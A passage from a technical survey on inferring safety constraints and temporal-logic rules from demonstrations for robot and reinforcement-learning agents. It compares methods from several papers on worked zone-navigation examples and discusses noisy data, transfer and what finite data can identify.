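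The learner starts with a tree that contains exactly the demonstrated runs. It then generalises by merging states that seem to play the same role, which makes the automaton smaller and lets it accept runs that nobody demonstrated. But a merge can generalise too far. For example, if the robot's learner merges the state before a visit to green with the state after it, the automaton will accept runs that enter blue too early.

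The designer can impose the safety formula after learning, by removing every unsafe run from the finished automaton. This guarantees safety but may misrepresent the operators' preferences. Suppose that, in some state, a bad merge has produced probabilities of 0.5 for turning left, 0.3 for going straight on and 0.2 for an unsafe move. After removing the unsafe move, the learner must rescale the others to 0.625 and 0.375. This makes the remaining runs through the state more probable relative to runs elsewhere, although no operator showed such a preference.

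Watanabe and colleagues therefore impose the formula during learning. Each state of the growing automaton is linked to a state of a second automaton that tracks the safety formula, and the learner merges states only if every accepted run stays safe. They prove that the final automaton never accepts an unsafe run. In their case studies, this also reproduced the demonstrators' preferences more accurately than removing unsafe runs after learning.

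The guarantee covers only what the designer wrote down. If the formula mentions reefs but not fishing nets, the learner may still generalise to runs that go through a net. The syntax Watanabe and colleagues give for safety formulas has G and X but no form of "until", so it can express "never red" but not "no blue before green". The learning method is less restrictive because it uses an automaton for the safety formula, and "no blue before green" has an automaton with just three states.

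## Inferring a constraint when the demonstrator's goal is known

A learner that has only demonstrations must infer both what the expert was trying to do and what the expert was avoiding. Often the goal is already known, as when a driver wants to reach the next city quickly or a courier wants to reach an address. Constraint inference takes this goal as given and infers only the constraints, using cases where the demonstrator passed up a better route. If a demonstrator could have arrived sooner by driving through a red zone but went around it, a ban on red zones would explain the detour.

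### Which ban explains the detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume a demonstrator who usually takes good routes and occasionally takes worse ones. The probability of a run ξ with return R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible runs. A ban removes some runs from this sum and so makes the remaining ones more probable.

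Suppose the robot loses one point per step and can reach its destination in four steps through red, five through blue or six over open floor. The demonstrator takes the open floor on all three recorded runs.

| | No ban | Ban on blue | Ban on red | Ban on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the route through red | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the route through blue | 0.24 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
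| Probability of the open floor | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Probability of all three demonstrations | 0.0007 | 0.0017 | 0.019 | 1 |

A ban doesn't change the returns of the demonstrated runs, so it can make them more probable only by removing other runs. The best ban therefore removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration. Of the two single bans, the ban on red removes more, because the route through red was the most probable before any ban.

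Without further limits, this rule always forbids everything that no demonstrator did, which is useless. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only bans on a single state, a single action or a single feature of the environment. Their algorithm adds these bans one at a time, best first, and stops when another would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour. They prove that the chosen bans remove at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

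In one test, Scobee and Sastry simulated 100 demonstrations on a grid of 81 cells. The algorithm found forbidden cells, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so hardly any demonstrator would have made that move anyway, and demonstrations provide no evidence of a ban that doesn't change what demonstrators do.

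In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first estimated the walkers' reward from recordings in the empty room. From the recordings with the obstacle, the algorithm then inferred enough forbidden cells to make walking anywhere on the obstacle unlikely, but it also banned three cells where there was no obstacle. When the assumed reward doesn't explain a detour, the method attributes the detour to a ban, so an error in that reward can lead it to infer a prohibition where the walkers only had a preference.

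A single demonstration that crosses a zone also rules out a ban on that zone. In the running example, the demonstrator may enter blue after visiting green, so the algorithm can't ban blue, and the detour to green remains unexplained. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their algorithm might be extended to infer constraints on history, because it already tracks which features have occurred so far in a run.

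Later work extended the method to large and continuous environments, where nobody can list the states. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same calculation and represents the constraint with a neural network. Such a network can estimate how likely each step is to be safe, and multiplying the estimates gives a score for the whole run. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, object that this score is too strict, because a run of 100 steps that are each 99 per cent likely to be safe scores only 0.37. The opposite error is also possible, since a large enough reward can outweigh doubts about safety. Their method values each step separately, so that an agent in an unfamiliar state can learn to return to familiar ones. It produces a policy but no statement of the constraint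 that an inspector could read.

### Readable rules from a decision tree

Baert and colleagues learn constraints that people can read. Each step of each demonstration becomes a point whose coordinates are features such as speed and distance. A one-class decision tree, which can be trained on acceptable examples alone, encloses these points in boxes. For each feature, the tree estimates where the points are dense and cuts the range into intervals around the dense parts. It splits on the feature that gives the cleanest cut, then repeats this inside each interval.

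In their introductory example, an agent travels from the bottom left of a square to the top right, and the upper left part is forbidden. The experts drive along the bottom and then up the right-hand side. With x and y as the coordinates, the tree produces two boxes:

- x between 0.1 and 0.7, and y between 0.1 and 0.3;
- x between 0.7 and 0.9, and y between 0.1 and 0.9.

The program then writes everything outside the boxes as a formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of rules joined by "or", each made of simple conditions joined by "and". The formula is true when a step violates the constraints. Here it has six rules. Five merely describe the outer edges of where the experts drove, such as "x < 0.1". The sixth, "x between 0.1 and 0.7, and y above 0.3", describes the forbidden area.

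The method first uses the goal when Baert and colleagues train a new agent that earns the task's reward and receives a penalty of 1 for each step that breaks a rule. During training, they count how often the program checks each rule and how often the agent breaks it. They then delete the rules that the agent rarely breaks, with a threshold of 0.1 per cent in their published examples. A rule that a reward-seeking agent keeps breaking probably blocks a route to higher reward that the experts chose not to take. In the example, only the sixth rule remains.

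This pruning makes the formula shorter but ties it to one task. If a forbidden zone lies far from the agent's route, the method deletes the ban because the agent never enters the zone. The formula would then not keep an agent with a different destination out of it.

A related method, from *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023), uses the goal earlier, to train an agent that ignores the constraints. The method treats states that this agent visits as examples of violations if they look unlike anything in the demonstrations. A rule learner then learns a rule that separates these states from the experts' states. In a simple navigation task, the area covered by both the learned rule and the true constraint was 86 per cent of the area covered by at least one of them.

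### A gap in the safety argument

Baert and colleagues support the decision-tree method with an argument about convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A policy's feature expectations are the average values of its features over its runs. They claim that policies that obey the true constraints have feature expectations that form a convex set, so a policy whose feature expectations lie inside a known safe set is itself safe. They also claim that the boxes provide such a set, reasoning that each box is convex and that a union of convex sets is convex.

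The last claim is false in general, and the paper's own example disproves it. The points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) both lie in the boxes, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), lies outside them, in the area that the sixth rule forbids.

A check on average position can therefore reject an agent that never breaks the rule and accept one that does. If an agent spends half its time at (0.2, 0.2) and half at (0.8, 0.8), every step is permitted, but its average position, (0.5, 0.5), is in the forbidden area. If it spends half its time at (0.6, 0.8) and half at (0.9, 0.8), its average position, (0.75, 0.8), is permitted, but half of its steps break the rule.

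The training procedure doesn't depend on convexity, because it checks every step against the formula. A convex region would be worse here, since any convex region that contains the experts' L-shaped path also contains part of the forbidden area. But without the convexity argument, a policy that stays within the boxes isn't guaranteed to be safe, because the boxes include points that no expert visited.

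### Rules of the road, and rules of the data

Baert and colleagues also applied the method to highD, a collection of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways. After pruning, the simplest rules were:

- drive at between 20.67 and 47.47 metres per second (about 74 to 171 km/h);
- keep the sideways speed below about 0.95 metres per second;
- stay at least 18.83 metres from the vehicles ahead and behind in the same lane;
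- stay at least 4.42 metres from the left edge of the road and 2.02 metres from the right edge.

The rules about distance are sensible, but the minimum speed is a product of the data. The method forbids any value outside the range seen in the demonstrations, and none of the recorded drivers went slower. A car that brakes for a traffic jam breaks this rule. If it keeps its speed, it will soon break the rule about distance and then hit the car in front. The learned formula cannot express that slow driving is right in some situations missing from the demonstrations.

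Another rule pushes the car towards the left when the next lane is clear for a long way ahead and behind. Baert and colleagues call it debatable whether anyone would want this behaviour. German law requires drivers to keep to the right.

Although these rules were imperfect, the agent that learned under them collided and left the road less often in simulation than two agents without them, one of which had a handmade reward that penalized both failures. The agent with the rules also earned more reward. Such rules can thus improve an agent's driving in traffic that resembles the data.

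In their transfer experiments, Baert and colleagues tested whether inferred constraints still work when the robot or task changes. They used two simulated robots, a simple "Point" robot and a two-wheeled "Car", and two tasks, driving to a goal and pushing a box to a goal. The robot must avoid hazards in all four combinations, so the same constraints might work in each. Each table cell gives the average reward, followed by the average cost of real violations.

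| Constraints learned from | Used for Point, goal | Used for Point, push | Used for Car, goal | Used for Car, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Point, push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
| Car, goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Car, push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

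Constraints learned from the pushing task are too strict for the goal task. The Point robot's reward falls from 13.9 to 0.5, and its violations become rare mainly because it achieves almost nothing. Constraints learned from the goal task are too loose for the pushing task, where the Point robot's violations roughly double. Results are mixed when constraints are transferred between robots on the same task. The Point robot does nearly as well with the Car's constraints as with its own, though with more violations, while the Car loses two thirds of its reward with the Point robot's constraints. The learned formulas evidently describe both what a robot had to avoid and how that particular robot did that particular task.

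These rules are propositional, so they can't express the robot's requirement about blue. Expressing it would require the extension to temporal logic that Baert and colleagues plan.

### ILCL: a search for formulas against a reward-seeking agent

ILCL, a system by Cho and colleagues, infers temporal formulas from demonstrations and a known reward. It alternates between two programs. The first searches for a formula that the demonstrations satisfy and the agent's runs violate. The second trains an agent to maximize reward while obeying that formula. The first program then uses the new agent's runs to search for a better formula.

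**The search for a formula.** Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, ILCL uses a genetic algorithm:

1. The first generation contains simple formulas about measurements, such as G(d_red > c) or (d_blue > c) U (d_green < c′), with the numbers left blank, and some random variations on them. Besides the usual operators, ILCL has "release": φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ holds, or to the end if φ never holds.
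2. For each formula, an optimiser looks for the numbers that give the highest score. The score is the share of the agents' runs that violate the formula, but it drops to zero if even one demonstration violates it. A penalty for size favours short formulas.
3. The best formulas become parents. The algorithm swaps parts between two formulas, replaces or deletes a part of one, or inserts a new operator, and then repeats the second step with the offspring.

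The search needs no template and runs for at most four or five generations per round, depending on the task. The ten measurements in the navigation task give 860 possible starting formulas, so ILCL uses only some of them.

ILCL trains the agent on the product of the environment and the formula's automaton. At the end of each run, it computes a cost between 0 and 1 based on whether the run violated the formula and how severely, as measured by robustness.

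ILCL spreads this cost over the steps of a run by giving each state-action pair the average cost of all stored runs that contain it. If a certain turn occurs in four stored runs with costs of 0, 0, 1 and 1, its cost is 0.5. Harmless actions that happen to occur on bad runs are also assigned some cost, but these errors tend to average out over many runs. The training algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, raising the weight for as long as the agent violates the formula too often.

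Suppose the first agent in the alternation between training and search has learned from the reward alone. Of its 100 runs, 60 cross red, 30 avoid red but enter blue before green, and 10 happen to do neither. G(not red) scores 0.6, and the full rule G(not red) and (not blue U green) scores 0.9. If the search returns only G(not red), the next agent avoids red but still takes shortcuts through blue, so adding the second half would raise the score in the next search.

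In this example, a formula that also rejected the ten lawful runs would score 1, because ILCL counts every run by an agent as a run to reject. As the agents improve, more of their runs are lawful, and the score increasingly favors formulas that are too strict. The demonstrations and the penalty for size counteract this. ILCL also compares the agents from all rounds with the experts and returns the formula whose agent acts most like the experts, which may not be the last formula.

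### How well ILCL works

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks. In each, the experts followed a known formula, which the learner didn't see.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | What changed in the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | never enter red, and avoid blue until green | 20 | larger floor, different zones |
| Navigation 2 | visit red, then green, then blue | 20 | larger floor, different zones |
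| Wiping | don't touch the surface before the starting point, then keep pressing on it | 100 | wavy surfaces |
| Peg in a shallow hole | keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper during insertion | 100 | holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10 |

Three of the five baselines, including the neural-network method from 2020, infer constraints. The other two imitate the expert by learning a reward and dividing the task into stages. The main measure was the violation rate, the share of runs that break the true rule at any point.

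In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its rewards were close to the experts'. Its highest violation rate was on the first navigation task, the running example of the red, blue and green zones, where 32.5 per cent of runs broke the rule. Cho and colleagues report that this is 50.4 per cent lower than the best baseline's rate.

For the transfer test, Cho and colleagues trained new agents in new environments under the formulas ILCL had already learned. ILCL again had the lowest violation rates. Every baseline broke the rule on more than 85.9 per cent of its runs, with one exception on the wiping task, where the agent often got stuck at the start. On the peg task, ILCL still had a violation rate of 63.3 per cent. These violations were very small, but a single bad step makes the whole run count as a violation. Cho and colleagues also attribute the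 rate partly to the training method, which penalizes violations and so lets an agent accept some in return for a higher reward.

The comparison with the three constraint-inference baselines is less informative than it looks. The baselines evaluate one state and one action at a time, so they couldn't have represented most of these rules with any amount of data. All the methods also received the measurements that the true rules depend on, so ILCL didn't have to learn that distances to the zones mattered, only how to combine them.

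Cho and colleagues then used a formula learned in simulation to train a real robot arm to insert a peg into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. The arm succeeded in all three, after four hours of optimisation for each. They present this as a demonstration and report no violation rates.

### What the learned formulas permit

A high violation rate can mean that the learned formula is wrong or that the agent disobeys it. To separate these causes, Cho and colleagues took one learned formula per task and looked only at runs that satisfied it. The share of these runs that broke the true rule was 1.3 per cent for the first navigation task, 18.5 per cent for the second, 0 per cent for the wiping task and 11.2 per cent for the peg task. These figures measure how well the formulas match the true rules, and are little guide to how safely the agents behave.

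For the running example, ILCL learned a formula that, apart from small differences in the distances, is

(G(not red) and not blue) U green.

If the robot first reaches green after step 0, this formula is equivalent to the true rule, because the part before U must hold at step 0, where G(not red) covers the entire run. But if the robot starts in green, U is satisfied immediately, so the part before it doesn't apply and the robot may drive through red at any time.

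The formula for the second navigation task is further from its target. The true rule is F(red and F(green and F blue)), and ILCL returned

((F blue) U green) U red.

It contains the right colours and looks like a chain of three visits. The table compares the two formulas on four short runs.

| Run | True rule | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| ∅, {red}, {green}, {blue} | true | true |
| ∅, {red}, ∅ | false | false |
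| {green}, {red} | false | true |
| ∅, {blue}, {green}, {red} | false | true |

On the two-step run in the third row, the outer U requires a step in red, which is step 1. It also requires "(F blue) U green" to hold at step 0, which it does because the robot is already in green. The learned formula is therefore true even though the robot never visits blue. In the last row, the robot visits all three zones in reverse order, and the formula is still true because a run that starts in red satisfies it whatever happens afterwards.

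Every run that obeys the true rule also satisfies the learned formula, so the formula's only errors are accepting runs that break the rule. Whether these errors occur depends on the layout. The formula accepts the reverse order, green before red, only when the robot can move from green to red in one step. If the robot crosses open floor between them, as on the run ∅, {blue}, {green}, ∅, {red}, the formula is false, because the robot does not visit green again after the open-floor step. The formula may therefore work well on a floor with widely spaced zones but can fail badly where the zones are close together.

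Small errors in the distances may also account for some of the 18.5 per cent. The learned formula counts blue as reached at a distance of 0.041, while the true rule requires 0.04. Minimising lost time gives an agent a reason to turn round between these distances, where only the learned formula counts blue as reached.

### Ruling out formulas with cheaper runs

ILCL tries to reject every run that its agents produce. A more careful learner would reject only runs that can't have been allowed. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, do this by assuming that the demonstrator is nearly optimal, meaning that each demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of any lawful run with the same start and goal, for a known δ.

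Suppose a demonstrated path is 10 metres long and δ is 0.25. The shortest lawful path is then at least 10/1.25 = 8 metres long, so any path shorter than 8 metres must break the rule, even though nobody has labelled it. The learner uses this as follows:

1. Find a smallest formula that the demonstrations satisfy and that all the counterexamples collected so far violate.
2. Ask a planner for a run that satisfies this formula and is too cheap to be lawful.
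3. If there is one, the formula permits too much. Add the run to the counterexamples and return to step 1. If there is none, return the formula.

The first step extends Neider and Gavran's solver method. It can also locate the boundaries of zones, using the mathematical conditions that a locally optimal path must satisfy. If a path bends where there is no known obstacle, the edge of some zone must have caused the bend.

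One of Chou and colleagues' examples has the same structure as the robot's rule about blue. A robot must fetch a mug, then go to a coffee machine, and then to its goal. In one room, the coffee machine is on the way to the goal. From a demonstration in this room, the learner found that the mug comes before the coffee, but not that the coffee comes before the goal, because dropping that requirement would not have allowed a shorter path. Even twenty demonstrations in this room would not have helped. In a second room, the rule made the path longer, because the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the learner found the complete rule.

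In a harder test, a simulated robot arm with seven joints prepares a drink. It must press the button on a tap, grasp a cup and take the cup to a customer, and it must hold the cup level once it has grasped it. Chou and colleagues recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality. The learner needed three attempts:

- The first formula let the arm visit the button and the cup in either order, and required a level cup only from the moment the arm reached the customer.
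- The second required a level cup from the moment of grasping, but still allowed either order.
- The third was the true formula.

Each attempt took about 30 minutes. Both demonstrations also passed through an area where the arm could have handed over the cup, but the learned formula doesn't include this area. Passing through it took no extra effort, so no constraint was needed to explain the visit. A learner that looks for the strictest formula might have required the arm to pass through that area.

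Chou and colleagues prove that if some formula makes the demonstrations optimal to within a factor of 1 + δ, their algorithm returns a shortest such formula. The proof requires a planner that always finds a better run than the demonstration when one exists. For complicated machines, they use a faster planner that can miss better runs, so the algorithm may accept a formula that permits too much.

The evidence is also weaker when the demonstrator is less skilled, because the learner can safely reject fewer runs. For the drink task, δ was 0.7, so only runs that cost less than 59 per cent of a demonstration counted as unlawful. If the demonstrator's costs are unknown too, the learner has to guess them and start again whenever a guess fails, and the search may never end.

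## What finite and faulty data can settle

Finding small formulas is NP-complete. Unlimited computing power would remove that obstacle, but a learner would still have only finitely many recorded runs, each of finite length, and some might be wrong. Even error-free recordings leave some of the simplest safety rules undecided.

### "Never" or "not in the first thousand steps"

Suppose the robot must never enter blue, so the true rule is G(not blue). A weaker rule bans blue only in the first n steps. The two rules agree on every run of at most n steps. ZoneEnv cuts off every run after 1,000 steps, so no data from it can distinguish "never blue" from "no blue in the first 1,000 steps". Runs of 2,000 steps could rule out the weaker rule with n = 1,000, but not the one with n = 2,000.

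In practice the gap is usually wider. Acceptable runs never distinguish the two rules, because a run without blue obeys both. To rule out the rival, the learner needs an unacceptable run on which the robot first enters blue at step n or later. If the robot enters blue by step 40 on every unacceptable run, a ban on blue for only steps 0 to 40 fits all the data, however long the runs are, and a robot trained under that ban could drive into blue at step 41.

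Learners return "never" only because they prefer short formulas. G(not blue) has two symbols if "not blue" counts as one, while the ban on blue from step 0 to step 40 has 121 (41 copies of "not blue", 40 "and"s and 40 weak nexts). A preference for strict formulas would also favour "never" over this ban, but without a size limit it would favour even stricter formulas that fit the same data, such as "never blue, and no run longer than 1,000 steps".

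The preference for short formulas is an assumption about rules that works if prohibitions rarely expire. It fails if the robot starts in blue on every unacceptable run, because the one-symbol formula "not blue", which only bans starting in blue, is then enough to fit the data. Whether the preference works also depends on the formula language. In the language that Chou and colleagues use, every "always" carries a time interval, so a ban that lasts for the first 41 steps takes no more symbols than one that lasts for the whole run.

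### When examples determine a formula

The general question is which formulas a finite set of examples can identify. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026), a set of labelled examples uniquely characterises a formula within a language if the formula fits all the examples and every other formula in the language that fits them is equivalent to it. Any learner that fits the data must then return the right formula or an equivalent one, however it chooses among formulas that fit.

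For example, take the formula "green and X green" in a language that has only X and "and". Three runs characterise it:

- acceptable: {green}, {green}
- unacceptable: ∅, {green}
- unacceptable: {green}, ∅

If the language also contains "or", the same runs no longer suffice. The formula "(green and X green) or blue" fits them too, because none of them enters blue.

In full LTL on finite traces, no formula has a unique characterisation. Suppose the longest recorded run has 1,000 steps. LTLf can express "this run has more than 1,000 steps" as 1,000 strong nexts followed by "true". The formula "the robot obeys its rules, or this run has more than 1,000 steps" then fits every recording that the true rules fit, but it permits anything on longer runs.

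A smaller language can exclude such rivals. ten Cate and colleagues classified every selection from the usual connectives and temporal operators, including a strict version of F that means "at some later step" and ignores the present one. With at least two propositions, every formula in the language has a unique characterisation by finite runs only if the selection lies within one of these six sets:

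- strict F, X, "and", true
- F, "or", true, false
- F, "not", true, false
- F, strict F, X, true
- X, "not"
- strict F, "not"

The third set can express "never blue" as "not F blue", and a few runs are enough to identify it within that set because the set cannot express "no blue in the first n steps". But none of the six sets contains U, and none contains both "and" and "or", so they are too weak for most of the requirements a designer would want to learn.

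Removing X, and with it the ability to count steps, is not enough to make examples work. ten Cate and colleagues take their example of this from Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022), in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*. The language has only F and "and". For the robot, the target could be F(fast and blue), which is true if the robot ever speeds in a blue zone. Its rivals are

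F(fast and F blue), F(fast and F(blue and F fast)), and so on.

A run in which the robot speeds in blue satisfies every rival, because F includes the present and a single step can satisfy every item. If the robot never speeds in blue, each item needs a separate step, so a run of 1,000 steps can't satisfy a rival with 1,001 items. That rival therefore agrees with the target on every recording of up to 1,000 steps.

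Like the target formula, the rival bans speeding in blue zones, but it also bans alternating too often between driving fast and being in a blue zone. A robot that correctly slows down for every blue zone would therefore break the rival formula after 500 visits.

A learner does better if it goes through all formulas in a fixed order of preference and returns the first one that fits the data. For such a learner, ten Cate and colleagues show that every LTL formula has a finite set of runs from which the learner returns that formula, and that adding more correct data never changes the result. For each earlier formula in the order that isn't equivalent to the target, the set must include a run on which the two differ. The five traces that left "not blue U green" as the only smallest formula are such a set. Choosing the runs requires knowing the target, so a learner given only recordings can't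 tell whether they include the runs it needs, although a limit on formula size leaves only finitely many candidates to separate.

### Patterns that stand for many runs

Infinite runs would remove some of the ambiguity. A run that alternates forever between speeding outside blue and driving slowly in it violates F(fast and blue) and satisfies all the competing formulas. Infinite runs don't help with "never blue", since a robot that enters blue does so after a finite number of steps. Ten Cate and colleagues therefore also consider runs that continue after infinitely many steps, such as endless open floor followed by blue. Nobody can record such a run, but a finite pattern can serve the same purpose.

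A schematic example is a pattern of conditions in sequence, where a starred part may repeat any number of times or be absent. Stars can't be nested, and a pattern can't offer a choice between sequences. A formula fits an acceptable pattern if it is true of every run that matches the pattern, and an unacceptable one if it is false of every such run.

The pattern "open floor*, blue", labelled unacceptable, rules out every ban that expires, because for any n it includes a run with n steps of open floor before blue. Four patterns are enough to determine the robot's complete formula, G(not red) and (not blue U green), within all of LTLf:

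| Pattern | Label |
|---|---|
| anything*, red, anything* | unacceptable |
| open floor* | unacceptable |
| open floor*, blue without green, anything* | unacceptable |
| open floor*, green without red, (not red)* | acceptable |

Every possible run matches at least one of these patterns, and no run matches two with different labels, so the patterns determine the label of every run. Changing the second pattern's label to "acceptable" turns strong until into weak until.

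Ten Cate and colleagues prove that a finite set of patterns always suffices on finite traces for formulas built from strict F, "and", "or", true and false. They believe this fails for full LTL but have not proved it.

The extra power comes from the person who supplies the labels, because labelling a pattern means judging infinitely many runs, whereas a recording shows only one. For example, marking "anything*, red, anything*" as unacceptable is nearly the same as writing the constraint "never red".

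### Four explanations for one bad run

So far the data have been correct. Now suppose that the trace ∅, {blue}, {green} turns up among the acceptable runs, although the true rule is "not blue U green". There are at least four explanations:

- *A wrong label.* The run was unacceptable, and someone filed it in the wrong place.
- *A wrong observation.* The robot was on open floor at step 1, and the detector reported blue.
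- *A missing observation.* The robot crossed green before it entered blue, and the recorder lost that step.
- *An imperfect demonstrator.* The recording and its place in the collection are as intended, but the driver broke the rule.

Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the trace doesn't show which explanation is right, so a learner has to assume a kind of error in advance.

When some labels may be wrong, the usual approach is to look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a share κ of the traces. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) does this with a MaxSAT solver. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), Gaglione, Roy and colleagues tested the approach on 148 data sets from 12 formulas, after changing 5 per cent of the labels. With κ = 0.10 and a limit of 900 seconds, it usually found a formula where a learner that had to fit every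 label ran out of time.

This tolerance can make the learner miss a safety rule, especially one that is rarely violated in the data. Suppose 5 of 100 runs are unacceptable because the robot entered red, and many more because it entered blue too early. With κ = 0.10, the learner can return "not blue U green", treat the five red runs as labelling errors, and never learn the ban on red.

### Traces with a few wrong values

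*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) presents a method for handling wrong observations. The method assumes that at most k values in each trace are wrong, where a value is the truth or falsity of one proposition at one step. For each observed trace t, the learner considers a set C(t) of candidates, containing every trace that differs from t in at most k values. A three-step trace of the robot has nine values, so for k = 1 there are ten candidates, including t itself.

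The learner looks for a small formula that gives the right verdict on at least one candidate for each observed trace. The solver chooses the formula and also sets a variable z for each candidate, which is 1 if it selects that candidate and 0 if it doesn't. A selected candidate for an acceptable trace must satisfy the formula, and one for an unacceptable trace must violate it. Within these conditions, the solver minimises

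(1/|T|) × Σ over t in T of Π over c in C(t) of (1 − z_c),

where T is the set of observed traces. The product is 1 if the solver selects no candidate for t and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the share of observed traces that the formula cannot explain, and it must not exceed κ.

Each observed trace is one of its own candidates, so any formula that fits without this tolerance also fits with it. The method can drop a spurious rule that the learner would otherwise have had to accept because of a sensor error, but it adds no evidence for the true rule. The number of candidates also grows quickly with k. A 1,000-step trace with three propositions has 3,001 candidates for k = 1 and about 4.5 million for k = 2. In the experiments, the errors affected one proposition within a window of at most four steps.

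Fahim and colleagues compared their method with an earlier learner that tolerates only wrong labels. Their method lets the user list propositions that the formula must mention, so they also tested a version of the earlier learner with that option. The table shows what each learner returned for six formulas.

| True formula | Earlier learner | Earlier learner with required propositions | Fahim and colleagues |
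|---|---|---|---|
| G(q → G p) | not q | q → G p | G(q → p) |
| F q → (not p U q) | q | (p → q) U q | not p U q |
| G(not p) | G p | not p | not p |
| G(not p) or F(p and F q) | X p | q → X p | (q → p) U p |
| F p | p | p | p |
| F q → (p U q) | q | p U q | p U q |

They count five of the six results as a partial recovery of the temporal relationships, which is generous, since two of the six contain no temporal operator. For the ban G(not p), the method returned "not p", which forbids p only at step 0. This formula is the expiring ban from the start of this section with n = 1. Here the preference for short formulas favours the wrong answer. In three rows, the method returned exactly what the earlier learner did with the required propositions. Its clearest gains are in the first two rows.

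In another test, the rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four cases, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This reverses the rule, and an air conditioner that never comes on satisfies the formula. The fourth result was a nine-symbol formula that requires the air conditioning to stay on for the whole run if it is on at the start. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary, and these formulas are not yet fit to serve as constraints.

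### Uncertain detectors and lost steps

Instead of limiting the number of errors, a learner can attach a probability to each observation. Even a good detector gives weak evidence of a rare event. In an example from Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, a robot moves on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its detector is right 99 per cent of the time, both when a machine is there and when none is. If the detector fires, the probability that the robot has found coffee is

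(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

More than a third of the alarms are false, because the robot spends so much more time in cells without coffee.

Parac and colleagues learn a reward machine from such data. For each uncertain trace, they draw ten exact traces according to the probabilities and penalize the learner for each one that its machine fails to explain. The learner can therefore ignore improbable traces, but it may also ignore a valid run that is rare, so they add examples generated from the machine learned so far. The method also assumes that the agent observes without error whether each run ended in success or failure.

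On most tasks, agents with learned machines did about as well as agents with handwritten ones, while a learner that assumed the detectors were always right did much worse. With sensors at 80 per cent confidence, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Errors accumulate along a sequence. If each of five detections is independently right with probability 0.8, all five are right on only about a third of runs.

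Missing observations are easier to handle if the recorder marks the gap. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) gives a temporal logic a third truth value for what a monitor can't yet determine. If ? marks a missing step, the trace ∅, ?, {blue} leaves "not blue U green" unknown, because the robot may have been in green at step 1. The trace {green}, ?, {blue} satisfies the formula whatever happened in between. The paper is about monitoring, but a learner could treat every way of filling the gap as a candidate, as Fahim and colleagues do with wrong values.

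Unmarked gaps are worse because they can make a lawful run look like a violation. For example, if the recorder silently drops step 1 from ∅, {green}, {blue}, ∅, the trace becomes ∅, {blue}, ∅. The method of Fahim and colleagues can't correct this because it compares only traces of equal length.

### Demonstrators with bad habits

Imperfect demonstrators can obey the rule but waste time or energy, or they can break the rule. Chou and colleagues allow only for the first kind of failing. Violation cost and Shah and colleagues' likelihood both tolerate occasional violations of a formula.

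Neither of these helps with a habit that most demonstrators share. Random sensor errors partly cancel out as the data grow. But if most drivers clip the corner of a blue zone on their way to green, more recordings add evidence against the intended rule. The learner will find the rule the drivers followed, and only someone who knows the intended rule can tell that it is the wrong one.

### A condition the learner has no word for

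A learner can go wrong even when its data are complete and correct, because it can only build formulas from the propositions it has. Suppose the blue zones are steep ramps where a robot with a low battery gets stuck. The demonstrator follows the rule "not blue U charging", which means it stays off the ramps until it has been at a charger. The learner has propositions for red, blue and green but none for charging.

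All the recordings come from hall A, where every green zone has a charger and there are no chargers anywhere else. "Charging" and "green" are therefore true at exactly the same steps, and the learner returns "not blue U green". In hall B, the charger is on open floor, not in the green zone.

| Hall | Trace the learner receives | What happened | True rule | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ∅, {green}, {blue} | charged in green, then took the ramp | true | true |
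| A | ∅, {blue}, {green} | took the ramp before charging | false | false |
| B | ∅, {green}, {blue} | never charged | false | true |
| B | ∅, {blue}, ∅ | charged at step 0, then took the ramp | true | false |

In hall B, the learned formula sends the robot up the ramp with a low battery and forbids a safe route. More recordings from hall A can't reveal the problem, because the two rules agree on every run there.

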